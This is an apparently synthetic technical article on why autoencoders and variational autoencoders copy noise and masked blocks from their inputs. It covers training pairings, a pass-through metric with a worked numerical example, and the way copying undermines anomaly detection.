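# Why autoencoders reproduce noise and masks in their input, and how to train them not to

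## Autoencoders, corrupted inputs and how copying is measured

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input, such as an image's pixel values, into a list of numbers called the code or latent representation, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the code. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data, learn features for tasks such as classification, flag unusual inputs and, in the variational form described below, generate new images. Several large image generators contain an autoencoder.

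Inputs often have defects, such as grain in a photograph taken in poor light, a missing strip in a scan, or gaps in a dataset that someone filled with zeros. Autoencoders often copy these defects, reproducing them along with the rest of the input. Copying is a fault in a network meant to restore damaged images, but not in a compressor for an archive of X-ray images, which should preserve everything in the file.

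### Encoder, decoder and loss

An autoencoder's encoder f turns an image x into a code f(x), and its decoder g turns the code into an output g(f(x)). In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010), the typical encoder multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and squashes each result into a fixed range. Current networks stack many such layers. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the output is from a target. A plain autoencoder's target is its own input, and the usual loss is the squared error ‖g(f(x)) − x‖², the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. This loss does not distinguish the picture from its defects, and *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) notes that it encourages a network to represent noise as well as signal, especially when the decoder is powerful.

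Most autoencoders have a bottleneck, meaning a code smaller than the input. In a typical example from Lu (2026), a textbook on generative models, a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, about 3.1 million numbers, is reduced by a factor of 256 to a code of 12,288 numbers. When the encoder and decoder are both linear (only matrix multiplications) and the loss is the squared error, the best bottleneck of K numbers keeps the K directions along which the data vary most, as in principal component analysis. A code as large as the input, or larger, is called overcomplete. Vincent and colleagues point out that an overcomplete autoencoder can reach zero error by learning the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged.

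A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. For each input the encoder outputs a mean m and a variance s² for every entry of the code. The network draws a random code z from that distribution, decodes it, and compares the result with the input. The loss has two terms:

‖x − g(z)‖² / (2v) + KL

The left-hand term is the reconstruction term, where v is the decoder variance, the assumed variance of the pixel noise around the decoder's output. A squared error of 12 adds 50 to the loss when v is 0.12 but only 6 when v is 1, so a small v penalizes errors heavily. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. It is half the sum of m² + s² − 1 − ln s² over the entries. This is zero when the encoder outputs exactly the prior, and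 the code then carries no information about the input. The prior is mainly useful for generation. Because the codes of real images stay close to it, a random draw from it should decode into something like an image.

### Kinds of corruption

Additive noise adds a separate random value to each pixel. In uniform noise, these values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a, and their variance is a²/3. In Gaussian noise, they follow a bell curve with a chosen variance. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) includes both among the standard choices, along with salt-and-pepper noise, which sets a random subset of pixels to the lowest or highest possible value. Vincent and colleagues choose black or white with equal probability for each affected pixel. They also use masking noise, which sets a random fraction of the pixels to zero.

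A block mask erases a connected region instead of scattered pixels. *Mask2Restore* (2026), a method for removing speckle from ultrasound images, picks random anchor points and masks a square of N by N pixels centred on each. The masked share of the image therefore depends on the number of anchors, the block size and how much the blocks overlap. The method fills its blocks with random values because a network can locate a block of constant zeros from brightness alone. Most block masks in the literature use a constant value, which also makes them the easiest corruption to spot in an output.

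Additive noise leaves some information about the original in every pixel, whereas masking erases some pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. As Vincent and colleagues stress, a network can restore an erased pixel only from the statistical dependence between pixels. The average of many copies of one scene approaches the clean scene if each copy has fresh zero-mean noise, but it approaches the scene at 70% of its brightness if each copy has a random 30% of its pixels set to zero.

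### Clean and corrupted training data

An autoencoder can reproduce a defect in two situations that people often confuse. In the first, an engineer trains the network on clean images and then gives it a corrupted one. The output depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned to inputs unlike its training images. In the second, the training images themselves had the defect, so reproducing it may have lowered the training loss at every step. The two situations need different remedies. They also allow different measurements, because a lab with only corrupted images has no clean originals to compare with.

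In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on clean images with corrupted input. They took publicly released NVAE models (deep, many-layered VAEs) trained on complete photographs and had them reconstruct new images with parts set to zero. The models tended either to keep the zeros or to fail in other ways, such as producing oversaturated colours.

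For the training itself there are four ways to pair an input with a target.

| Training input | Target | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | The same clean image | Plain autoencoder on clean data |
| Corrupted image | The same corrupted image | Plain autoencoder on corrupted data |
| Corrupted image | The clean original | Denoising autoencoder |
| Corrupted image | A second copy of the same original, corrupted independently | Noise2Noise training |

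In *Noise2Void*, Krull, Buchholz and Jug (2018) compare the three pairings with a corrupted input, for noise that has mean zero and is independent between pixels given the clean image. They write that when the noisy image is its own target, an ordinary network "will degenerate and simply learn the identity". This applies to networks that can pass the whole input through. *From Core to Detail* (2026), a paper on another class of generative models, trained small autoencoders on face images of 2,352 values with Gaussian noise, using either the clean image or the noisy input as the target. The codes had between 10 and 500 numbers. Measured against clean held-out images, errors ranged from about 0.0016 to 0.012 per value, and the two versions' errors differed by at most 0.00004. The narrow codes kept out most of the noise even without clean targets. Each comparison rests on a single training run,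 but the gap was this small at all six code sizes.

Using a second corrupted copy as the target, an approach that comes from *Noise2Noise* (2018), works even though the target is as noisy as the input. The noise in the second copy is independent of the input, so no network can predict it. It adds the same constant to every network's expected loss and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) states in an equation that the weights that minimise the error to the second noisy copy also minimise the error to the clean image. The argument requires noise with mean zero. If 30% of the target's pixels were set to zero, the squared error would train the network to produce images that are too dark.

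### A test for copying

The following test for additive noise uses h for the whole network (encoder and decoder) and n for the added noise.

1. Set aside images that training did not use. The gap can be large: a big autoencoder in *From Core to Detail* had a training error 3 to 7 times below its held-out error, even though every training step used fresh noise.
2. Add noise to each image once, and keep the clean image x, the noise n and the corrupted image x + n. Every model under comparison should get the same corrupted images.
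3. Run the network on x + n and on x.
4. Record the error to the clean image, ‖h(x + n) − x‖², and the error to the corrupted input, ‖h(x + n) − (x + n)‖².
5. Record the pass-through: take the change in the output, h(x + n) − h(x), multiply it pixel by pixel with the noise, add up the products, and divide by the squared length of the noise, ‖n‖².

Pass-through is the share of the noise that reappears in the output. It is 1 if the output changes by exactly n and 0 if the output does not change. Changes unrelated to the noise pattern, such as a slight overall brightening, contribute almost nothing, because their products with random positive and negative noise values cancel.

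Pass-through resembles an older measure from signal processing, a denoiser's average sensitivity per pixel. *Extending Stein's unbiased risk estimator to train deep denoisers with correlated pairs* (2019) estimates this sensitivity with the same inner product but a very small extra disturbance, whereas pass-through uses noise of the strength that matters in practice. For a linear network the two measures agree on average, but a strongly nonlinear network can resist tiny disturbances and still let large ones through. *From Denoising to Compressed Sensing* (2014) found that one random draw per image is accurate enough because images have so many pixels.

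Pass-through can be low even when smeared noise remains in the output. A filter that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it has a pass-through of only 1/9, but it leaves the noise as soft blotches and blurs the picture. The blur contributes to the error relative to the clean image.

Pass-through isn't a meaningful measure for masks, because the change a mask makes depends on the image. A mask filled with zeros, for example, subtracts the picture itself inside the block. It is more useful to record the error relative to the clean image separately inside and outside the block. Vincent and colleagues make the same split in training, giving the error on corrupted pixels and the error on untouched pixels separate weights.

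The test should also cover a range of corruption strengths. Braun and colleagues erased from 0% to 95% of the pixels at random in steps of 5%, and also removed whole regions, such as a square in the centre. Their models performed similarly at low levels and differed more as more pixels were erased, which a test at one mild level would have missed. The range should include 0%, because training on corrupted images can make a model worse on complete ones. When they trained the NVAE models further on images with half the pixels erased, the models coped somewhat better with erased pixels but got much worse on complete images. On the CIFAR photographs, encoding a complete test image took 16.93 bits per colour value, up from 2.91.

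### A worked example

The example here uses images of 10 by 10 pixels. Each clean image is the average image plus a mixture of ten fixed patterns, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The amount of each pattern is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the average image leaves a clean image with a squared length of 10 on average, or 0.1 per pixel if the patterns cover the image evenly. Every pixel then receives uniform noise between −0.6 and 0.6. The noise has variance 0.6²/3 = 0.12, so its squared length is about 12 per image, slightly more than that of the clean image. All errors below are totals per image. Papers often report the mean per pixel, which here is a hundredth of the total.

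A perfect copier outputs x + n, so its error to the clean image is the noise, 12. Its error to the input is 0, and its pass-through is 1. A network that always outputs the average image loses whatever distinguishes the clean image from that average, so its error to the clean image is 10. Its error to the input is 10 + 12 = 22, and its pass-through is 0.

Two other networks help interpret these numbers. One outputs half its input, which is an equal mix of the copier's output and the average image. The other projects the input onto the ten patterns, which keeps only the part of the input that the patterns can express.

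| Network | Error to clean image | Error to input | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copier | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Always the average image | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| Half the input | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Projection onto the ten patterns | 1.2 | 10.8 | 0.1 |

The projection is clearly the best of the four, but its pass-through is not zero. Noise has a component along each of the ten patterns, and the projection cannot separate these components from the picture, so 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 remains. *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for images on a curved surface of low dimension. Noise along the surface leaves an error per pixel of the order of the noise variance times the surface's dimension, divided by the number of pixels. Here that is 0.012 per pixel, or 1.2 per image.

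No column of the table is enough by itself. The useless average image has a lower error to the clean image than the copier does, and halving the input gives a lower error than either, even though it lets half the noise through. The copier has the lowest error to the input, but a high value does not show that a method is good, since the average image has the highest. Removing all the noise and nothing else would give an error to the input of 12. Ranking by pass-through alone would put the average image first.

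The same confusion arises with real images. The noise in *From Core to Detail* had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a perfect copier's output would have a squared error of 0.0025 per value against the clean image. The paper's small denoising autoencoder had a higher error, 0.00317 with a code of 100 numbers and 0.01195 with a code of 10, although the codes carried only 4% and 0.45% of the noise respectively. Nearly all of the autoencoders' error came from lost detail.

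When part of an image is masked, the error should be measured separately inside and outside the mask. If a 5 by 5 block of pixels in the worked example is set to zero, a copier has an error of 2.5 inside the block and 0 outside. A network that restored the block perfectly but blurred the other 75 pixels, with a total error of 2.5 there, would have the same overall error. The average-image network has errors of 2.5 inside and 7.5 outside. It matches the copier inside the block only because the average pixel value here is zero. With raw intensities averaging 0.5, the copier's error inside a black block would be 8.75.

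For additive noise the three measures are not independent. The output minus the input is the output's error to the clean image minus the noise. Squaring this and averaging over many images gives

error to clean = error to input + 2 × pass-through × noise − noise,

where "noise" stands for its squared length, 12 in the example. The copier gives 0 + 24 − 12 = 12 and the average image 22 + 0 − 12 = 10. The formula holds on average for any zero-mean noise that is independent of the image, which makes it a good check on a test script. If the three recorded numbers violate it by a wide margin, something is wrong. A common culprit is a line of code that clips noisy values back into the valid range, since noise on nearly black pixels then no longer has mean zero.

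The formula is also useful when there are no clean images. *Degrees of Freedom Analysis of Unrolled Neural Networks* (2019) uses the version for Gaussian noise, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which replaces pass-through with the network's sensitivity summed over all pixels. The small-disturbance method can estimate this sum from the noisy images alone. The sum is 100 for the copier, 10 for the projection and 0 for the average image. One draw gives only a rough estimate on an image this small. For the projection, the estimated share scatters by about 0.04 around its true value of 0.1, so the estimate has to be averaged over many images. Stein's estimate also requires the correct noise variance. If the variance were taken as 0.10 instead of 0.12, the projection's error would be estimated as 2.8 instead of 1.2.

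## Why a plain autoencoder reproduces noise and masks

A plain autoencoder trained on noisy images minimizes its loss by copying them, noise included. Its target is the noisy image itself, so an exact copy has zero error, and leaving out any of the noise increases the error. If the training images are clean, the loss does not depend on how the network treats noise, so its starting weights, size and architecture determine whether it copies noise.

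### The best output under squared error

Call the input y, the target t and the output h(y). The same input can occur with different targets, because several clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The conditional mean m(y) is the average of all the targets that can go with y, weighted by their probability. For any network h,

average ‖t − h(y)‖² = average ‖t − m(y)‖² + average ‖m(y) − h(y)‖².

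The cross term from expanding the square averages to zero because, for a given y, m(y) − h(y) is fixed and t − m(y) averages to zero by definition. The network has no influence on ‖t − m(y)‖², so the loss is lowest when it outputs exactly m(y). *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) uses this proof for networks that learn to predict a clean image from a noisy one, but it works for any target.

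The best output for a noisy pixel depends on the training target. Suppose a pixel's clean value is 0 with probability 3/4 and 0.6 with probability 1/4, and that uniform noise between −0.6 and 0.6 is added. The noise is equally likely to produce an input of 0.3 from either value, so given that input, the clean value is still 0 with probability 3/4, and its conditional mean is 0.15. If the target is the clean pixel, the best output is 0.15, which has an average squared error of 0.0675, compared with 0.09 for copying the input. If the target is the noisy pixel, the best output is 0.3, because the target for this input is always 0.3.

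The same holds for whole images and for every kind of corruption. When an image with a black block is its own target, the output with the lowest loss includes the block. A network that restored the original picture perfectly would have a higher loss, because its output would differ from the target wherever the block had been.

Vincent and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from information theory. They show that minimising the reconstruction error maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input. Noise is part of the input, so a code that records the noise has more mutual information with the input. They conclude that a network needs some constraint beyond retaining information to separate useful information from noise. Any such constraint leaves a reconstruction error above zero.

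### The reward for noise in the output

The formula that links the three measures in the copying test also shows how much copying pays. When the noisy image is its own target, the error to the input is the loss itself, and on average

loss = error to clean − 2 × (n · h(y)) + ‖n‖².

Here n · h(y) is the sum over all pixels of noise times output. The last term is 12 whatever the network does, so the network can lower its loss either by moving its output closer to the clean image or by making its output correlate with the noise.

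The correlation between the noise n and the output h(y) depends on how much each output pixel changes per unit of change in the same input pixel. Let S be the sum of these sensitivities over all pixels. For independent Gaussian noise, the average of n · h(y) is exactly the noise variance times the average of S, a result known as Stein's identity. Copying therefore lowers the loss by 2 × noise variance × S on average. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) writes out the whole expansion in this form. If the noise is correlated between pixels, the correlation also depends on each output pixel's sensitivity to neighbouring input pixels, as *Learning to Recorrupt* (2026) notes.

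The worked example uses uniform noise, so the identity changes slightly. For a single pixel, integrating by parts gives the noise variance times a weighted average of the sensitivity. The weight is proportional to a² − n², so it is largest when the noise is near zero and falls to zero at ±a. A linear network has the same sensitivity everywhere, so the weighting makes no difference and the formula is exact for any independent noise of the given variance.

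The reward is 24 for the copier (S = 100) and 2.4 for the projection (S = 10). This difference of 21.6 is twice the projection's advantage from being closer to the clean image, so the copier has the lower loss.

We can look at each direction in the image separately. Suppose a direction contains only noise, and the network multiplies it by a gain g between 0 and 1. Letting the noise through adds 0.12g² to the error against the clean image, but it also adds a reward of 0.24g. The reward is larger than the added error for every gain in this range, and the difference is largest at g = 1. Partial denoising is therefore not stable for a network with enough capacity, because letting a little more noise through always lowers the loss.

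*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the distance to the noisy input underestimates the true error. This matters in practice because that distance is the number a training script prints. Adding 2 × noise variance × S to the loss cancels the reward exactly. *Noise2Score* (2021) says this term keeps such a network from the trivial identity mapping. Training with it is one of the methods for data without clean originals.

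### Linear autoencoders and principal components

A bottleneck limits copying because the network cannot keep all of its input. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance, as in principal component analysis, and its loss is the variance of the directions it drops. Vincent and colleagues credit the proof of this to Baldi and Hornik (1989).

In the worked example, the noisy images have variance 1.12 along each of the ten patterns, 1 from the picture and 0.12 from the noise. Along each of the other 90 directions, the variance is 0.12, all from noise. A code of k numbers encodes the patterns first and, if k is larger than 10, also encodes directions that contain only noise.

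| Code size k | Loss on noisy images | Error to clean image | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

The pass-through is k/100 in every row. Up to a code size of 10, each extra number in the code lowers both the loss and the error to the clean image. Beyond that, each extra number lowers the loss by 0.12 and raises the error to the clean image by 0.12. Choosing the code size by the loss on noisy validation images would therefore give 100, the worst choice in the table. The change in slope is a hint that 10 is better, since the loss falls by 1.12 per number up to 10 and by only 0.12 afterwards. With photographs, the loss rarely bends this sharply, because the variance of their components declines gradually.

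Variance is also a poor guide to what matters in a picture. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained classifiers on the small photographs in TinyImageNet after reducing each image to some of its principal components. Test accuracy was 45% with the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which held only 20%. Much of what identifies an object is therefore in directions of low variance, where even moderate noise is about as strong as the picture itself. A smaller code removes this identifying detail along with the noise.

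Noise of equal strength in every pixel adds the same variance to every direction, so with unlimited data the order of the principal components does not change. With limited data, faint patterns get lost. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a single pattern hidden in noise. For large images with equal noise in every pixel, principal component analysis finds the pattern only if the number of images per pixel exceeds 1/β², where β is the pattern's variance divided by the noise variance. A pattern with a tenth of the noise variance would need about 100 images per pixel, or 10,000 images if each has 100 pixels.

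Noise that differs between pixels causes a worse problem. Suppose one pixel of the worked example comes from a faulty sensor element and has noise of variance 2 instead of 0.12. That pixel now varies more than any of the ten patterns. A linear autoencoder with a code of ten numbers uses one of them almost entirely for the faulty pixel and loses most of one pattern, even though the code would be exactly the right size without the fault. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise differs between pixels and its variance has no upper limit across them, principal component analysis fails to find the pattern at any fixed number of images per pixel, however large. This happens because a linear autoencoder reduces reconstruction error most by capturing the directions with the most total variance, which includes each pixel's own noise. If the network instead has to predict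 a hidden pixel from the others, capturing that pixel's own noise no longer reduces the error. In their model, a linear network trained this way does find the pattern given enough images.

Nonlinear networks can reach the same solution. Vincent and colleagues note that an overcomplete network with squashing functions can come close to the identity by keeping its weights small, so that it stays in the range where those functions are almost linear. They add that other solutions are possible, and that using the same weights in the encoder and decoder makes the nearly linear solution harder to reach.

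Training time matters as well as code size. Gradient descent on a linear network learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance. A one-layer network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, trained on the noisy images from zero weights, reproduces the noise directions at only 27% of their strength by the time it reproduces the ten patterns at 95%. Its error to the clean image is then about 1.9. If training continues, the loss falls towards 0 but this error rises to 12. Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order in deep autoencoders, both convolutional and fully connected, which learned the high-variance components first. Stopping early therefore removes some noise but also fine detail, and the loss on noisy images can't be used to decide when to stop.

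### Networks trained on clean images

Training a plain autoencoder on only clean images neither rewards nor penalises copying noise. All the clean images in the worked example are mixtures of the ten patterns, so the training loss depends only on what the network does to such mixtures. The identity and the projection both reproduce them perfectly, with a loss of exactly 0. So does every linear network that reproduces the ten patterns, whatever it does to the other 90 directions. Those 90 directions account for 10.8 of the noise's squared length of 12.

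For a single linear layer the starting weights decide among these solutions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, show why. Every step of gradient descent changes the weights only in their response to the training images. In any direction perpendicular to all of those images, the layer keeps the weights it started with. Three starting points for the worked example give three different networks, even though all of them end with zero loss:

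- Starting weights of zero lead to the projection. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, describe this solution as a projection onto the span of the training data. The error to the clean image on noisy input is 1.2.
- If the layer starts as the identity, the loss is zero at once and training changes nothing. The error is 12 and the pass-through is 1. A network that adds its layers' result to an unchanged copy of the input starts close to this point if the layers begin with small weights.
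- Random starting weights with variance 1/100, a common choice for 100 inputs, leave the other 90 directions scrambled. The error is about 12, the same as for the copier, but the pass-through is only about 0.1 because the noise comes out in a different pattern from the one that went in.

Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, also breaks the tie. The squared weights sum to 100 for the identity and 10 for the projection, and no other zero-loss solution has a smaller sum than the projection. Even a weak penalty therefore leads to something close to the projection. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for linear networks and finds that the effect persists in deep ones, though less directly.

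A bottleneck of ten numbers prevents the autoencoder from learning the identity function, so the decoder can output only mixtures of the ten patterns. The encoder can still respond to the other 90 directions without affecting the training loss. If it does, it converts noise in those directions into false amounts of the patterns, and the error relative to the clean image is above 1.2. If the training images contain a little noise, the encoder's response to those directions does affect the loss.

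A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and this can force it to learn to copy its input. A layer with a single 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights, and reproducing one image of 100 pixels gives 100 equations for them. Unless the image is unusually uniform, the only solution is a weight of 1 at the centre and 0 around it. This filter is the identity, so it also copies noise and masks perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is the only solution for a single layer when the patches of the training image are varied enough.

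They also trained networks without a bottleneck to reproduce one handwritten 7, then gave them other images. Convolutional networks with up to five layers reproduced nearly everything, apart from flaws at the edges, while a network with 20 layers returned the 7 whatever its input. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole image, did neither reliably. Shallow ones produced random speckle, and deep ones tended towards the 7. Larger filters made the five-layer convolutional network's outputs blurrier, and filters that covered the entire image made it return the 7 as well. When trained on 60,000 digits, the 20-layer convolutional network also reproduced its input closely, even for patterns that looked nothing like digits. Two fully connected networks with the same training reproduced digits well but failed on the other patterns.

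Radhakrishnan and colleagues found the opposite extreme in large networks trained on few images. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network with direct connections between its early and late layers, on one photograph. Given white squares or pure noise, it returned the photograph. A fully connected network with 14 layers, trained on 20 digits, turned arbitrary inputs into one of those digits in a single pass. These networks show that large capacity does not by itself lead to copying, but they would be useless for restoring a damaged image they had not seen before. In practice, people usually train a convolutional network on many varied images, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a network will probably copy its input.

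### A masked block under the identity and the projection

The tie between identity and projection also determines how a network handles a mask. When that network has been trained on the clean images of the worked example, it may be given an image with a 5 by 5 block set to zero. The identity copies the block unchanged, so its error is again 2.5, the squared length of the missing quarter of the picture.

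The projection returns the mixture of the ten patterns closest to the damaged image. The missing piece is part of the image, and on average its component along the whole image is a quarter of that image. The projection therefore returns the whole image at three quarters of its strength, which gives a squared error of 0.25² × 10 = 0.625. The rest of the missing piece has a squared length of 1.875. If the patterns have no special relation to the block, this remainder is spread evenly over the 99 other directions, and the projection keeps nine of them. That adds 1.875 × 9/99 = 0.17, for a total error of about 0.8.

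About 0.3 of this error is inside the block and 0.5 outside, because the projection partly fills the hole but also dims undamaged pixels. For repair, it would be better to keep the original pixels outside the block and use the network's output only inside it, which leaves an error of 0.3. The total of 0.8 depends on the patterns, and it can rise to 2.25 if some of them lie mostly inside the block, because the mask then removes nearly all trace of them. Large blocks in real images tend towards this case, because the pixels most closely related to a missing pixel are usually its neighbours, which are missing too.

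### Anomalies that an autoencoder reproduces

Copying also undermines a common use of autoencoders, the detection of unusual inputs. The network is trained only on normal data, and its reconstruction error, measured against the input, serves as the score. This method assumes that the network will reproduce unfamiliar things badly. In the worked example, a scratch of squared length 4 that is unrelated to the patterns adds 3.6 on average to the projection's score, because the projection keeps only a tenth of that squared length, but it adds nothing to the copier's score.

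*BoRAD* (2026) calls this failure the identity shortcut and attributes it to excess capacity, which lets the network copy its input instead of learning what normal data look like. To prevent this, *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) recommends limiting the information in the code. A small code prevents the network from learning the identity function, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with a very small code can still reproduce anomalies perfectly.

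Bouman and Heskes start with principal component analysis, whose projection returns any mixture of its patterns unchanged, whatever the amounts. In the worked example, an image that contains 50 units of the first pattern and nothing else has a squared length of 2,500, compared with 10 for a typical clean image. The projection reproduces this image exactly, so it scores 0, while an ordinary image with noise scores 10.8. The detector would therefore rank the extreme image as the most normal one. Bouman and Heskes prove that such points exist at any distance from the training data, for both principal component analysis and linear autoencoders.

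They tested nonlinear networks experimentally, first on points in a plane. They drew 100 points from a bell-shaped cloud, from each of two such clouds, or from a noisy curve, and trained autoencoders that compressed each point to a single number. Most of these networks used ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Well outside the data, they found areas where the reconstruction was nearly perfect, in one case better than for much of the normal data. Their explanation is that no further unit switches on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one there and the argument for linear autoencoders applies. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did not extrapolate in this way. But when the data consisted of two clouds, the sigmoid networks reproduced some points in the empty space between them better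 than many of the normal points.

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a code of only two numbers on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They searched the possible codes for ones that decode to images with a low reconstruction error. One such code, far from the training codes, produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, produced a mix of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for the normal data. No threshold on the reconstruction error could flag either image without also flagging every normal one.

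These two images came from a deliberate search, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary defects go undetected. The problem appeared only in some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. Some areas with low error vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. The failure is hard to rule out because someone with only normal data cannot tell from the training loss whether their network has it.

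Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, add evidence from images that nobody constructed to fool the network. They repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal images and the other seven digits as anomalies. The reproduced network ranked a random anomaly above a random normal image 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a version with a code of nine numbers, the digit 1 had a small reconstruction error although the training data contained no 1s. Yamaç and colleagues argue that the digit 1 lies among the mixtures the network had to keep to represent 4, 5 and 7.

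They also trained a plain autoencoder on high-quality photographs and tested whether its reconstruction error could reveal damage it had not been trained on. Over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater scenes, it did no better than guessing, averaging 50.4%. It reproduced clean photographs with a mean squared error of about 0.00005% of the squared pixel range, and the most strongly blurred ones almost as accurately. Because it copied the blur, its error did not distinguish blurred photographs from clean ones.

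The same network detected the damage perfectly in the one test with additive noise, but that does not show that it removed the noise. Suppose a network reproduces the ten patterns exactly and lets through 99% of the noise in every other direction. Its score is 0 for every clean image and about 0.001 for a noisy one, so a threshold between the two separates them perfectly. But its error relative to the clean image is about 11.8, nearly that of the perfect copier. A good detection score therefore cannot replace a measurement of the pass-through.

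Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained detector for anomalies that it reproduces too well. With a code of two numbers, this can be done by decoding each point on a grid of possible codes, running the result through the autoencoder again and looking for low errors far from the codes of the normal data. For larger codes, they suggest finding such points with an optimiser that adjusts the code. They expect distances or densities in the code space to be an unreliable alternative, because an anomaly can have nearly the same code as a normal image.

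## Why a variational autoencoder often copies too

The deep variational autoencoders (VAEs) that people use in practice often fail to filter out noise, largely because they were trained on clean images. A linear VAE trained on noisy images does filter it out without special training. A VAE's encoder adds randomness to the code, and the KL term penalizes information that the code carries about the input. Pixel noise takes a lot of information to describe, so the linear VAE lowers its loss by leaving it out.

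### A linear VAE trained on noisy images

A VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear can be solved by hand. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) shows that it has the same best solution as probabilistic principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of a few patterns, in random amounts, plus independent noise of equal variance in every pixel. The paper also proves that using the VAE's loss instead of the simpler method's adds no local optima where training could get stuck.

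Take one direction in which the training images have variance λ. The decoder turns a code entry z, which has variance 1 under the prior, into an amount wz of that direction, and the assumed pixel noise adds variance v. At the best solution the two parts add up to the variance of the data, so w² + v = λ. If an input contains an amount y of this direction, the best estimate of z is wy/λ. Decoding it gives w²y/λ, so the network multiplies the direction by

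gain = (λ − v) / λ.

If λ is no larger than v, then w is 0 and the direction disappears from the output.

The decoder variance v can be fixed or learned. If it is learned, the loss also contains ½ ln v per pixel, because otherwise v could grow without limit. The best v is then the average variance of the directions that the code leaves out.

In the worked example, a code of 10 to 99 numbers leaves out only directions that contain nothing but noise, so v becomes 0.12. The noisy images have variance 1.12 along each pattern, so the gain there is 1/1.12 = 0.893, and it is 0 in all other directions. No linear filter can do better, because the best gain is the picture's variance divided by the combined variance of picture and noise. The error against the clean image is 1.07, slightly below the projection's 1.2, and the pass-through is 0.09. The calculation uses only variances, so it holds for uniform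 noise too.

These figures apply when the decoder receives the mean code m. Decoding a random draw from the encoder's distribution instead would add 1.07 to the error, so the mean is better for restoring images.

The plain linear autoencoder with a code of 50 numbers had an error of 6 because it used 40 of them for noise. The VAE ignores those 40 entries. Researchers call this posterior collapse and usually regard it as a defect, but here it removes the noise. The KL term is the usual explanation for the collapse, but *Don't Blame the ELBO!* argues that the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data, is also responsible. In the example, the assumed pixel noise already accounts for the variance in those directions, so there is none left for the extra entries to explain.

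All of this depends on v. The table shows the results of training on the noisy images with a code of 100 numbers and v fixed at different values.

| Decoder variance v | Gain along the patterns | Gain along the other directions | Error to clean image | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 10.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.12 | 0.89 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.01 |

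The VAE copies nearly all the noise if v is too small and loses most of the picture if v is too large. Learning v does not solve this problem for a code of this size. With 100 entries, the code leaves out no direction, and every v up to 0.12 gives exactly the same loss once the ln v term is included. The VAE in the top row, which nearly copies its input, therefore has the same loss as the filter with v = 0.12.

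A code slightly smaller than the image is also risky when data are limited. With 1,000 training images and a code of 99 numbers, v becomes the smallest variance measured in any direction, which by chance is only about 0.06, and about half the noise passes through. A code of 20 numbers avoids most of this because v is then an average over the remaining 80 directions.

### Clean training images and the decoder variance

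When the training images are clean, λ in the formula for the gain is the variance of the clean images. In the worked example, this variance is 1 along each of the ten patterns and 0 elsewhere. A code with at least ten entries can capture all of this variance, leaving none for the pixel noise, so v shrinks towards 0 during training and the gain along the patterns rises towards 1. The VAE then passes on all the noise that lies along the patterns. At best it matches the projection, which has an error of 1.2.

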